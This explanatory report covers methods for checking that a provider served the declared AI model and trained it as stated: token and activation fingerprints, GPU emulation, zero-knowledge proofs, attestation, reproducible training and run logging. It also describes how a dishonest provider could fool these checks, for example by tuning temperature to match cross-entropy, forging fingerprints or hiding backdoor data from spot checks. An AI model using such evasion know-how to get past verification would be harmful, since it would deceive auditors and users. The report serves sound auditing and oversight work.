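Detection is harder when the reviewer's equipment differs from the provider's. The researchers pooled honest runs from different GPU types to see how much variation a reviewer would have to tolerate. For the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the simple average could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that made the software choose at random between the two leading tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps made both changes detectable.

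One honest setup, which ran the same model in a different serving library, produced gaps as large as those from a compressed cache. The researchers left this setup out of their main results for that model, and they let users judge whether such differences are acceptable. In a dispute, the two sides would need to agree on a tolerance before running the test, because whoever sets it afterwards can influence the verdict.

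The method requires that the reviewer can obtain the weights or trusts someone who has them, and that the provider fixed the seed before generating the answer. A provider who could choose the seed afterwards might search for one that fits a short, fabricated text. The provider only has to record the seed for the check. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so anyone can already spot-check a company that serves an open model.

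### When the seed is missing

Without the seed, a reviewer can still measure how unlikely the logged text is under the declared model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each logged token. In the toy case at temperature 1, looking up the order scores 0.45 and denying the request scores 3.95. If a long answer's average is much higher than is usual for the model's own answers, another model or setting probably produced it.

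The cross-entropy test needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, including quantization. A dishonest provider can also defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average cross-entropy matched that of the declared model, the test did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the swap, because the shared seed leaves the provider almost no choice about which tokens to output.

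### Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits, contain far more information than the chosen tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider store a compact fingerprint of the activations. The fingerprint is a polynomial that encodes the 128 largest activation values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. A reviewer later runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model, recomputes the activations and checks whether they are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

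TOPLOC's fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full values from Llama 3.1 8B. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the GPU types differed. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization when it uses its single threshold for all models. When they used a threshold suited to the model, however, TOPLOC's measurements detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. The universal threshold therefore seems to be the weakness, and a reviewer should calibrate the threshold on the model being checked.

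An alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. It needs 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints for the same accuracy. The table compares it with Token-DiFR, whose figures are for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

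| What the provider changed | Output tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Output tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| 8-bit cache for earlier tokens | 1,000 to 5,000 | about 4 to 20 |
| Different random seed | 100 to 500 | cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | up to a few thousand | cannot detect |

Fingerprints can't detect changes to the seed or temperature because they cover only the calculation of the logits. A provider could write a refusal by hand, run it through the correct model and store a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call fingerprinting a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation. Fingerprinting works better against cost-cutting, because a provider who serves the 4-bit copy would have to run the 16-bit model on the same text to forge the fingerprints, and would lose the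 savings.

### Imitating one chip's arithmetic on another

Any check that tolerates rounding differences leaves room for a deliberate change small enough to pass as rounding noise. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hawkeye* that nobody has shown such checks to be safe against a provider who exploits this. Their own system, also called Hawkeye, emulates the GPU so that results match bit for bit and no tolerance is needed.

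Two chips can return different results for the same calculation. The exact value of (65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0 because the small products are lost when added to the large ones. To imitate either chip, a program must add the products in the same order and round at the same points as that chip.

The team works out these details with specially chosen inputs. To find the order in which the chip adds 16 products, they pick a group of products, give them huge values that cancel to zero, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and set the rest to tiny values, such as 2⁻²⁰. If the chip adds the group separately, the huge values cancel before they meet the tiny ones and don't affect the total. If the chip mixes them, it loses some of the tiny values. Trying every possible group reveals which products the chip combines first.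 Further tests determine how many digits it keeps, which way it rounds and how it treats numbers very close to zero.

Hawkeye perfectly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every test, across three number formats with 8 or 16 bits. The provider doesn't have to change its kernels. The reviewer does the extra computing and needs the weights and the type of GPU. To repeat a whole answer, the reviewer must also know how the serving software divided the work between kernels, and on an ordinary server that division depends on the load.

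If the provider stored a hash of the logits with each answer, Hawkeye would expose the 4-bit model from a single token, because different weights almost certainly produce different logits. If the log contains only text, the evidence is weaker, because the 4-bit model may have produced the same words as the 16-bit model would have, and the rerun would then match.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

All the checks so far require someone to rerun the model with its weights, which many companies keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince others that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights. First the provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. For each output, it then computes a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

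Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum-check protocol. Over several rounds, this protocol reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about a single point, which the checker picks at random. A provider who starts with a false total can't know which point to prepare for, so the false claim almost certainly fails. For operations that aren't sums, the proof shows that each result appears in a table of correct values.

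Producing the proof takes far longer than checking it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. DeepProve, which covers every token of an answer, proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

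Cryptographic proofs are also becoming feasible for larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that splits the calculation into small pieces and merges their proofs. The final proof is the same size for any model, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a newer system, reached 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. As of August 12, 2026, outsiders could not rerun that benchmark.

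### Anthropic's FlashProve

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge proof methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that narrows the gap considerably. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting such proofs: a routing service may secretly substitute another model to save money, and an attacker may tamper with the output on its way to the user.

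Anthropic's researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open mixture-of-experts model. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, lists these costs:

- committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests
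- one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second
- the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and the user also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once
- checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one
- proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as normal serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same number.

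Proving every answer at 70 to 95 times the normal cost would be too expensive for most services, but a complaint involves only a few answers. FlashProve generates its proofs in batches after the model has answered (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A single request runs at 17.41 tokens a second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. In principle, a provider could therefore commit to its weights in advance, keep the prompts and answers, and prove only the disputed answers.

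The refund assistant probably couldn't use the prototype yet, because the limit for a whole request is 1,024 tokens. The hidden instructions, the refund policy and the conversation could easily exceed that. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

The system's security also depends on its software. The team used the proof language Lean to prove that a false claim can't pass the protocol's checks and that the protocol's proofs reveal nothing about the weights. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A fault there shouldn't let a false proof past a correct checker, but it could leak information about the weights.

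In the quantization example, a provider that committed to the 16-bit weights can't produce a valid proof for an answer those weights wouldn't give. But if it committed to the 4-bit copy and advertised that as the full model, every proof would pass. This is a practical concern, since the researchers' own tests used a public 4-bit version of Maverick. A trusted party, such as the evaluator who tested the model before release, therefore has to confirm which model the provider committed to.

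### Opening random samples of a calculation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) accept a weaker guarantee in return for much lower cost. Their method also starts with a commitment, but to the intermediate results of one particular run:

1. The provider runs the model and arranges all the intermediate results in a Merkle tree. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which it sends to the checker.
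2. The checker picks random paths through the calculation, leading from the output back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the values along those paths, with the hashes that link them to the tree. For a million results, each value needs only about 20 hashes.
4. The checker confirms that the revealed values belong to the tree and fit together.

The provider can't adjust its results after learning which paths the checker picked, because any change would alter the final hash. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proofs are somewhat larger than those of full cryptographic systems.

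A single check can miss a false calculation, so the method works best on a provider that answers many queries. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a particular cheat, 100 independent checks would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching it. The method therefore suits a regulator that monitors a service for months, or a contract with penalties for cheating, better than it suits the officer, who has only one refusal to check.

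The researchers tested the method on an image classifier and on Llama 2 7B, and their attempts to fake the intermediate results all failed. But their security argument concerns models that behave differently, and it relies on those models producing clearly different intermediate results. A 4-bit copy is supposed to behave like the original, so it is one of the harder swaps to detect this way.

Another version uses two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree about an output, the checker can repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until only a small part remains. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the calculation's size, so a calculation a thousand times larger needs only about ten more rounds.

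### Signed statements from the hardware

Some processors and AI chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program and model they are running. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and the weights as they load, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A reviewer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the approved versions, without anyone rerunning the model or revealing the weights.

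Attestation requires the reviewer to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a research organisation's summary of a meeting on verifying AI systems, notes that attestation depends on the chip's design, its manufacture and the handling of its keys. Attestation typically gives little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and a provider has such access to its own servers. Current versions are also generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

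Attestation has no detection rate comparable to DiFR's, because a signature is either valid or invalid. It can fail if someone extracts the key or deceives the hardware, and experiments on honest machines can't measure that risk. But companies can use attestation now. noze recommends it to those who need to show an auditor that inference took place in a controlled environment, provided they accept the limits the chip's vendor declares. Anthropic has also studied the underlying technology with the security company Pattern Labs, mainly to protect users' data and its own weights. In Anthropic's design, only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt the data.

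If a provider loads the 4-bit weights onto an attested server, the hash will be different, and the reviewer can detect the swap without examining any answers. But the provider could keep one server with the correct model for inspection and send customers' requests to other servers. To prevent this, the attested server has to sign each answer together with its prompt. A reviewer can't use an attestation made today to check last month's refusal unless the server signed that refusal.

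### What the checks leave open

If the refusal passes all of these checks, the officer knows that the declared model produced the logged text from the logged prompt. The refusal could still be wrong even though the model worked as declared, for example if the assistant retrieved an outdated refund policy. To find that error, the officer has to compare the policy in the prompt with the one in force that day.

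The log may also be incomplete or altered. If someone edited the prompt and left the answer alone, the answer would probably no longer fit the prompt, and a check could reveal the change. But a provider could edit the prompt, generate a new answer with the correct model and log both, and the new pair would pass. If the provider deleted the exchange, there would be nothing to check. Tamper-evident logs can reveal these edits and deletions if the provider set them up beforehand. Otherwise, the officer can ask the customer for a copy of the conversation and compare it with the log.

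## What it takes to make a training run reproducible

A reviewer has to examine the refund assistant's training to find out how its weights came to make refusals more likely. The reviewer may want to confirm that the developer used the data and settings it declared, or to test whether particular documents taught the model to turn customers down.

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors. The list of these effects is the gradient. In the simplest method, the new weights are the old weights minus the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. Developers of large models mostly use optimisers that also keep running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimiser state. Each step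 starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference at step 10 affects every later step.

### Rerunning, replaying or training a similar model

A reviewer who wants to reproduce training can try to:

- rerun the whole recipe, starting from the same initial weights, repeating every step and expecting the same final weights, bit for bit
- replay one step, by loading a checkpoint with its optimiser state, repeating a single update and comparing the result with the developer's record
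- train a similar model, by following the recipe and expecting the same behaviour at the same rate.

A similar model helps with general questions, such as whether the recipe tends to produce assistants that refuse refunds, but it can't show that the developer followed the recipe. If the developer secretly added a hundred documents, a reviewer who trained without them might get a model with almost the same test scores, though a bitwise comparison would expose the difference.

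Published weights, data and code are enough to train a similar model, if the reviewer can afford the computing, but not for a rerun or a step replay. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what else determines the weights, including the random numbers the software drew, the version of every library and the exact hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. The weights still diverged, and the finished models could make quite different predictions despite similar overall accuracy.

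To replay a step, the reviewer also needs checkpoints from the middle of the run, which some developers now publish. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the consortium OpenEuroLLM released its nine-billion-parameter model in December 2026 with earlier checkpoints, training logs, code and configuration. The consortium was still preparing the data from the final training phase for publication, so outsiders could not yet repeat that phase.

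### Where variation enters a training run

The initial weights are random numbers. Reusing a seed reproduces them on one kind of machine, but CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs produce different sequences from the same seed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model, Open-1B, whose training avoids this problem. Its random number generator computes the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so every machine gets the same number at the same position.

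A reproducible run must also process the training data in the same order. Ordinary training software shuffles the documents and divides them among the GPUs in a way that makes the order depend on the number of GPUs, so a reviewer with a smaller cluster would train on the same text in a different order. Open-1B's developers avoided this by defining a single sequence of text windows that depends only on the seed and the list of data files, and then dividing it among the GPUs. A developer can also log which examples went into each batch.

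Dropout switches off a random selection of the model's internal values at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. A fixed seed should repeat the selection, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the PyTorch routine that does this gave varying results for long inputs even with the same seed, and they wrote a replacement. Open-1B doesn't use dropout.

Kernels introduce rounding differences, as they do in inference. The problem is worse in training because cores that compute gradients often add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoids this by giving each group of cores its own running total and then adding the totals in a fixed order, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains.

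A large run also spreads each batch over many machines, which have to add their gradients before the weights change. NVIDIA's standard communication library adds the gradients in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. In Open-1B, the GPUs within a machine first exchange their pieces of the gradient, which involves no arithmetic. Each GPU then adds the pieces it received, always in the same order.

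Even with a fixed order, different types of hardware can produce different results. Some chips round once when computing *a* × *b* + *c*, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. PyTorch's deterministic mode doesn't solve this, because its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A developer can require reviewers to use the original GPU type. Open-1B's developers instead made every supported chip behave alike by always rounding twice and replacing the tiny numbers with zero.

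Finally, long runs break down and have to restart from a checkpoint. To continue exactly, the software needs the weights, the optimiser state, its position in the data and the state of its random generators. Open-1B's training took seven segments, and after each restart the developers compared hashes for the repeated steps. The software also skipped ten updates under a fixed rule for abnormally large gradients, and a replay can apply the same rule. Engineers have to log any changes they make to settings by hand.

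Hardware faults are harder to log because a defective chip can return a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of one large run, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that the corruption can resemble harmless rounding noise, or cause sudden jumps in the model's error and lasting changes to its weights. A rerun on working hardware would not match a run that contained such a fault.

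Developers therefore have to catch faults during the run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly hashing the copies of the weights on different machines to check that they are identical. These checks mainly catch faulty arithmetic, and they revealed one machine with that problem during a run. They also exposed several kernels that weren't deterministic. In *SCOUT* (2026), several machines replay parts of a step between training steps, and the system looks for a machine whose result differs. Only the replay has to be deterministic, so developers can use this method on an ordinary run.

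### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. It was intended for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking work done on strangers' computers. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier repeats the training steps in some of the intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The scheme's security depends on an argument that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible training history takes at least as much computing as training does.

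The verifier's weights will not match exactly on different hardware, so the verifier has to accept any that are close enough, which forgers can exploit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later attacks that produced false proofs with little computation, and lists a robust version of proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem. The method is also poorly suited to finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant one, and a check that covers only some steps and tolerates small differences could miss them.

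### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for this allowance in small training runs. They consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company did something else. An auditor then repeats the training, perhaps on a different type of GPU.

The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last digits of the longer numbers, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when a result lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit values. In a decimal example with rounding to one place, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4501 and the auditor's gives 2.4499, the trainer gets 2.5 and the auditor 2.4, and the two runs diverge.

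The trainer therefore records whether it rounded such results up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. Copying the trainer could cause an error when a result is far from a boundary, so the trainer marks those results and the auditor does not copy its rounding for them. For example, if the trainer had 2.5001 and rounded down to 2.5, an auditor who had 2.4999 and also rounded down would get 2.4.

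Both parties also hash the weights at intervals and store the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, the parties use binary search to find the first interval on which they disagree, and a judge has to rerun only that interval to see who is right.

The researchers tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning (further training) GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pairing of NVIDIA's A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti produced identical weights. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes a step, whereas saving all the weights at each step, as a strict version of proof-of-learning would require, takes 2.78 gigabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, but the trainer had to log far more because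 it couldn't tell in advance which ones.

A dishonest trainer could falsify some rounding decisions to choose among slightly different models. All of them would still come from the declared data and settings, so the researchers consider it unlikely that anyone could plant a particular backdoor this way. The practical limits are more serious. The auditor has to see the data and the weights and repeat the whole run, and the method doesn't yet work for training spread across many machines.

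### Open-1B and the replay of a single step

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026. The company wants to create a market where anyone can sell computing power, according to Gensyn's *Verde*, and needs a way to check work from suppliers it doesn't trust. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines.

All the arithmetic runs through RepOps, Gensyn's library of operations that give the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The auditor therefore needs no rounding log and can use one machine in place of the cluster. Gensyn published the full training data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a program for audits. To replay a typical step, this program does the following:

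1. It loads the weights and optimiser state from before the step, and rebuilds the batch of 1,152 text windows from the published data.
2. It does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. For each one, it computes gradients for six groups of four windows and adds them up.
3. It adds the totals for the eight GPUs in each machine, always in the same order.
4. It combines the six machines' totals in the same pairs as the cluster did: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
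5. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

The program keeps only a few sets of gradients at a time, so it doesn't need as much memory as the cluster has. Donaghy and colleagues don't say how long a replay takes. Judging by the speed of their cluster, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for the whole run, and a home computer would need longer. An auditor who picks a step between two published checkpoints also has to replay the steps leading up to it, which could take a day on the H100.

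Reproducibility made training much slower. On six machines, the reproducible version processed 217,500 tokens a second, about a fifth of the 1.136 million processed by an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model. Hashing at every step reduced this to 169,400. At PyTorch's speed, the same GPUs could have finished in about four days instead of four weeks. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and Open-1B scored lower, averaging 50.1 against 61.5 on ten tests.

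If Gensyn had trained on undisclosed documents, changed a setting or edited the weights between steps, a replay of the affected step would not match its published hash. But a replay can't expose a backdoor in the declared data. If someone had planted poisoned pages on the web before the data was collected, every replay would reproduce their effect, although auditors could still search the data for them.

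The audit also covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. A shop would need a model trained further to follow instructions and serve customers, and a tendency to refuse refunds could easily come from that later training. The RepOps library is proprietary, and a fault in it could affect the original run and the replay in the same way, so auditors have to trust it or find an independent way to check its results.

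### How much a spot check can catch

Suppose that a developer altered a fraction *f* of the steps and an auditor replays *k* steps chosen at random. Each replay misses the altered steps with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this gives:

| Altered steps | 10 replays | 100 replays | 1,000 replays |
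|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 8,100 steps) | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% (about 810 steps) | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (about 81 steps) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| A single step | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

An auditor who replays a hundred steps would almost certainly catch a developer who faked a tenth of the run to save money. Spot checks are much less likely to catch a backdoor, because one step contains 1,152 windows of text and could hold all the poisoned documents. The auditor also has to pick steps unpredictably. If the auditor saved time by replaying only the first step after each checkpoint, a developer who expected this could make the change in any other step.

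The formula assumes that replaying an altered step always reveals the alteration, which is true of a bitwise comparison. If a check with some tolerance detects only one altered step in ten, *f* is in effect a tenth as large. With 1% of the steps altered, 100 replays would then have a 9.5% chance of detecting an alteration instead of 63%.

To catch a single altered step, Gensyn proposes that many volunteers certify different steps until they have covered the whole run. A thousand people with one H100 each could do this in about a day. The result would depend on at least one honest person checking each step.

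### Retraining without the suspect data

Replaying a training run shows what the developer did, but not which data caused a behaviour. Suppose the refund assistant's training data included 5,000 transcripts in which staff refused refunds, and an investigator suspects that these taught the model to refuse. The developer can train a second model without the transcripts and compare how often the two models refuse the same requests.

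This needs the full data, a record of where the transcripts entered the run, and the ability to keep everything else the same. Donaghy and colleagues used the same logic to find a fault in an early version of Open-1B, whose gradients became far too large after about 2,000 steps. They changed one component at a time, including the attention kernel, data loader and learning rate. The fault disappeared only when they replaced the layers that used 8-bit numbers, which identified those layers as the cause.

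Removing data cleanly is harder than replacing a component. Open-1B's software joins documents end to end and cuts the text into windows of fixed length. If the developer deletes one document, all the later text moves forward and nearly every later window changes, so the new run differs in much more than the suspect document. This matters because Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the data altered a model significantly more than changing the type of GPU. The developer could avoid the shift by leaving the suspect document in place and excluding it from the gradient calculation, though the model would still read it as context for any text that followed in the same window.

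Even a clean removal produces a somewhat different model by chance, so the developer should also train several control models, each without 5,000 other transcripts chosen at random. If the refusal rate drops from 2% to 0.2% without the suspect transcripts and stays near 2% in the controls, the suspect transcripts are probably a cause. If the rate doesn't drop without them, they may still have contributed, since the model could have learned the same habit from other documents.

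Training each of these models costs as much as the training it repeats. The developer can reduce this cost by starting from the last checkpoint before the first suspect transcript. If the transcripts appeared only in a short fine-tuning phase at the end, the test may be affordable even for a large model.

### Training at the frontier

Slowing training to a fifth of its speed would be impractical for the largest models. But *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, later training and inference, with what the company calls minimal overhead. DeepSeek uses them for debugging, such as tracing sudden jumps in a model's error. These kernels fix the order of the additions, but that alone doesn't ensure identical results on different types of chip. Much of Open-1B's slowdown probably comes from supporting so many kinds of hardware, and a reviewer with access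 to the developer's own type of GPU wouldn't need that support.

Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Because the model produces its own training data, an exact rerun also has to reproduce inference. Xin and colleagues note that the program that generates attempts and the one that trains the model often assign different probabilities to the same token. They list four systems, including one from Thinking Machines Lab, that make the two match bit for bit.

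Matching probabilities doesn't make a run reproducible when attempts arrive in an unpredictable order. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an asynchronous system in which distant computers generate attempts with whatever version of the weights they have. The trainer stores the attempts as they arrive and learns from them. Network delays, which no seed controls, affect which attempts it uses and when.

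A developer could still save enough to replay a single update. *Optimizer batch replay*, a page from the small open-source tool retrain, lists what this takes: the tokens, their earlier probabilities, a measure of how much better or worse than expected each attempt did, the state of the random number generators and a hash of the starting weights. A reviewer can use these to confirm the update, but would need other evidence that the model generated the attempts and that the scores were right, such as the checks for inference outputs and a rerun of the scoring program.

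Frontier developers rarely share their training data or weights with outsiders, which also makes their runs hard to reproduce. A trusted auditor could replay steps on the developer's premises. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make such visits unnecessary, but in 2024 Srivastava and colleagues cited a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step, on a batch of 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Proofs for inference have become much faster since then.

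Open projects struggle with this phase too. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers publicly released everything needed to reproduce it. The team found that there was very little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning and that the open software was immature.

### Should open models have to be reproducible?

Programmers already have a practice called reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get a program identical, bit for bit, to the distributed one. A match shows that nobody added anything that isn't in the source. Hatta argues that AI models should meet a similar standard before they count as open. Nobody can read through a trillion weights, so users can only check the procedure that produced them. Calling a model open also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act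 exempts open models from some obligations.

Existing definitions require less. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which need not be identical. The organisation accepted this compromise because developers often can't legally redistribute their data. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy object that the compromise gives up on reproducing the original system. The highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework calls for the raw data, checkpoints and logs, but even these don't guarantee that a rebuilt model will have identical weights.

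Hatta would require a complete list of inputs, either deterministic training or a stated tolerance with a test for it, and disclosure of the software and hardware. Independent bodies would rebuild models and publish the hashes. For future systems that modify themselves, Hatta would also require a signed log of every modification, and every modification would have to keep the system reproducible. Hatta concedes that nobody yet knows how to meet that last requirement.

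The most obvious objection to requiring reproducibility is cost. Hatta accepts that fully reproducing a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and checking samples of the training run. Strict rules could also favour large companies that can afford to comply, so Hatta proposes scaling the requirements to the size of the model and letting developers share testing facilities. Open-1B is mixed evidence on whether smaller companies could comply. A company with 48 GPUs made its training run reproducible, but had to train on less data and ended up with a weaker model than its open rival.

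Data that developers can't share is a harder problem. A strict reproducibility rule would disqualify any model trained on personal or copyrighted material that the developer may use but not pass on, even if the developer disclosed everything else. If a trusted auditor replayed the training run, the public would have some assurance about the model, but other people still couldn't rebuild it.

Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, argues for truly open language models and credits earlier progress in machine learning to shared data, code and benchmarks. Researchers could build on one another's work and audit it reasonably well without reproducing it bit for bit, and that is still enough for improving methods. But if a hospital or a court needs to know whether a particular set of weights came only from the declared data, someone has to be able to replay the training steps.

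## What a deployed system must record, and for how long

Even if anyone could replay the training of the refund assistant's model, and its kernels gave the same logits every time, the shop might still be unable to repeat last month's refusal. The assistant's other parts also affect the outcome, and many of them leave no trace unless the shop records them.

### Why a reproducible model does not make a reproducible product

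When the customer's message arrives, routing software may choose which model handles it. A shop might send simple questions to a small model and disputes to a large one, but use the small one for everything at busy times. The same dispute could then go to different models depending on when it arrived.

The assistant's code next assembles the model's input. It adds the system prompt (the shop's hidden instructions), which staff can edit at any time, and the passages it found by searching the shop's documents. It may also add memory, such as a note from an earlier conversation that this customer has complained about two late parcels.

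The result can also change after the model has answered. Hydari and Iqbal point to the software that turns the model's text into an action, including its format checks, retries, fallback paths and time limits. If the order database takes six seconds to respond and the limit is five, the assistant may decide without knowing where the parcel is. A safety filter, often a separate model, may then replace the reply with a standard refusal. Tools and live websites, such as the delivery company's tracking page, also return different information on different days.

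Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. At the start of round *r*, its state *Sᵣ* consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment *Eᵣ*, which includes database contents and the time. The model produces an output *Yᵣ*, and then:

- the software reads an action from the output: *Aᵣ* = Parse(*Yᵣ*)
- the outside world responds: *Oᵣ* = Env(*Aᵣ*; *Eᵣ*)
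- the software updates the state: *Sᵣ₊₁* = Update(*Sᵣ*, *Yᵣ*, *Aᵣ*, *Oᵣ*).

A fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels make *Yᵣ* repeatable if the model's input is the same. They don't make the other steps repeatable, so the complaints officer needs a record of those steps.

### The run record, field by field

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging an agent's whole trajectory, because the final answer often doesn't show where a difference arose. They list the input as the model received it, the model's output, the action, the tool call and its result, format checks, retries, filter decisions and changes to the state. The table adds the details needed for an exact rerun and what people did.

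| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run number, customer's request number, start and end times | Which run is in dispute? |
| Exact model version, and the router's choice if there was one | Which model answered? |
| Versions of the assistant's code, prompt template and filters | Which software surrounded the model? |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | How much did chance matter, and can the draw be repeated? |
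| Serving software, GPU type and determinism settings | Could a rerun match bit for bit? |
| Complete input to each model call | What did the model have in front of it? |
| Retrieved documents with their versions, and the search that found them | Which refund policy did the assistant use? |
| Memory read and written | Did an earlier conversation affect this one? |
| Model's raw output | What did the model produce before other software changed it? |
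| Action, format checks, retries and timeouts | Did the software interpret the output correctly? |
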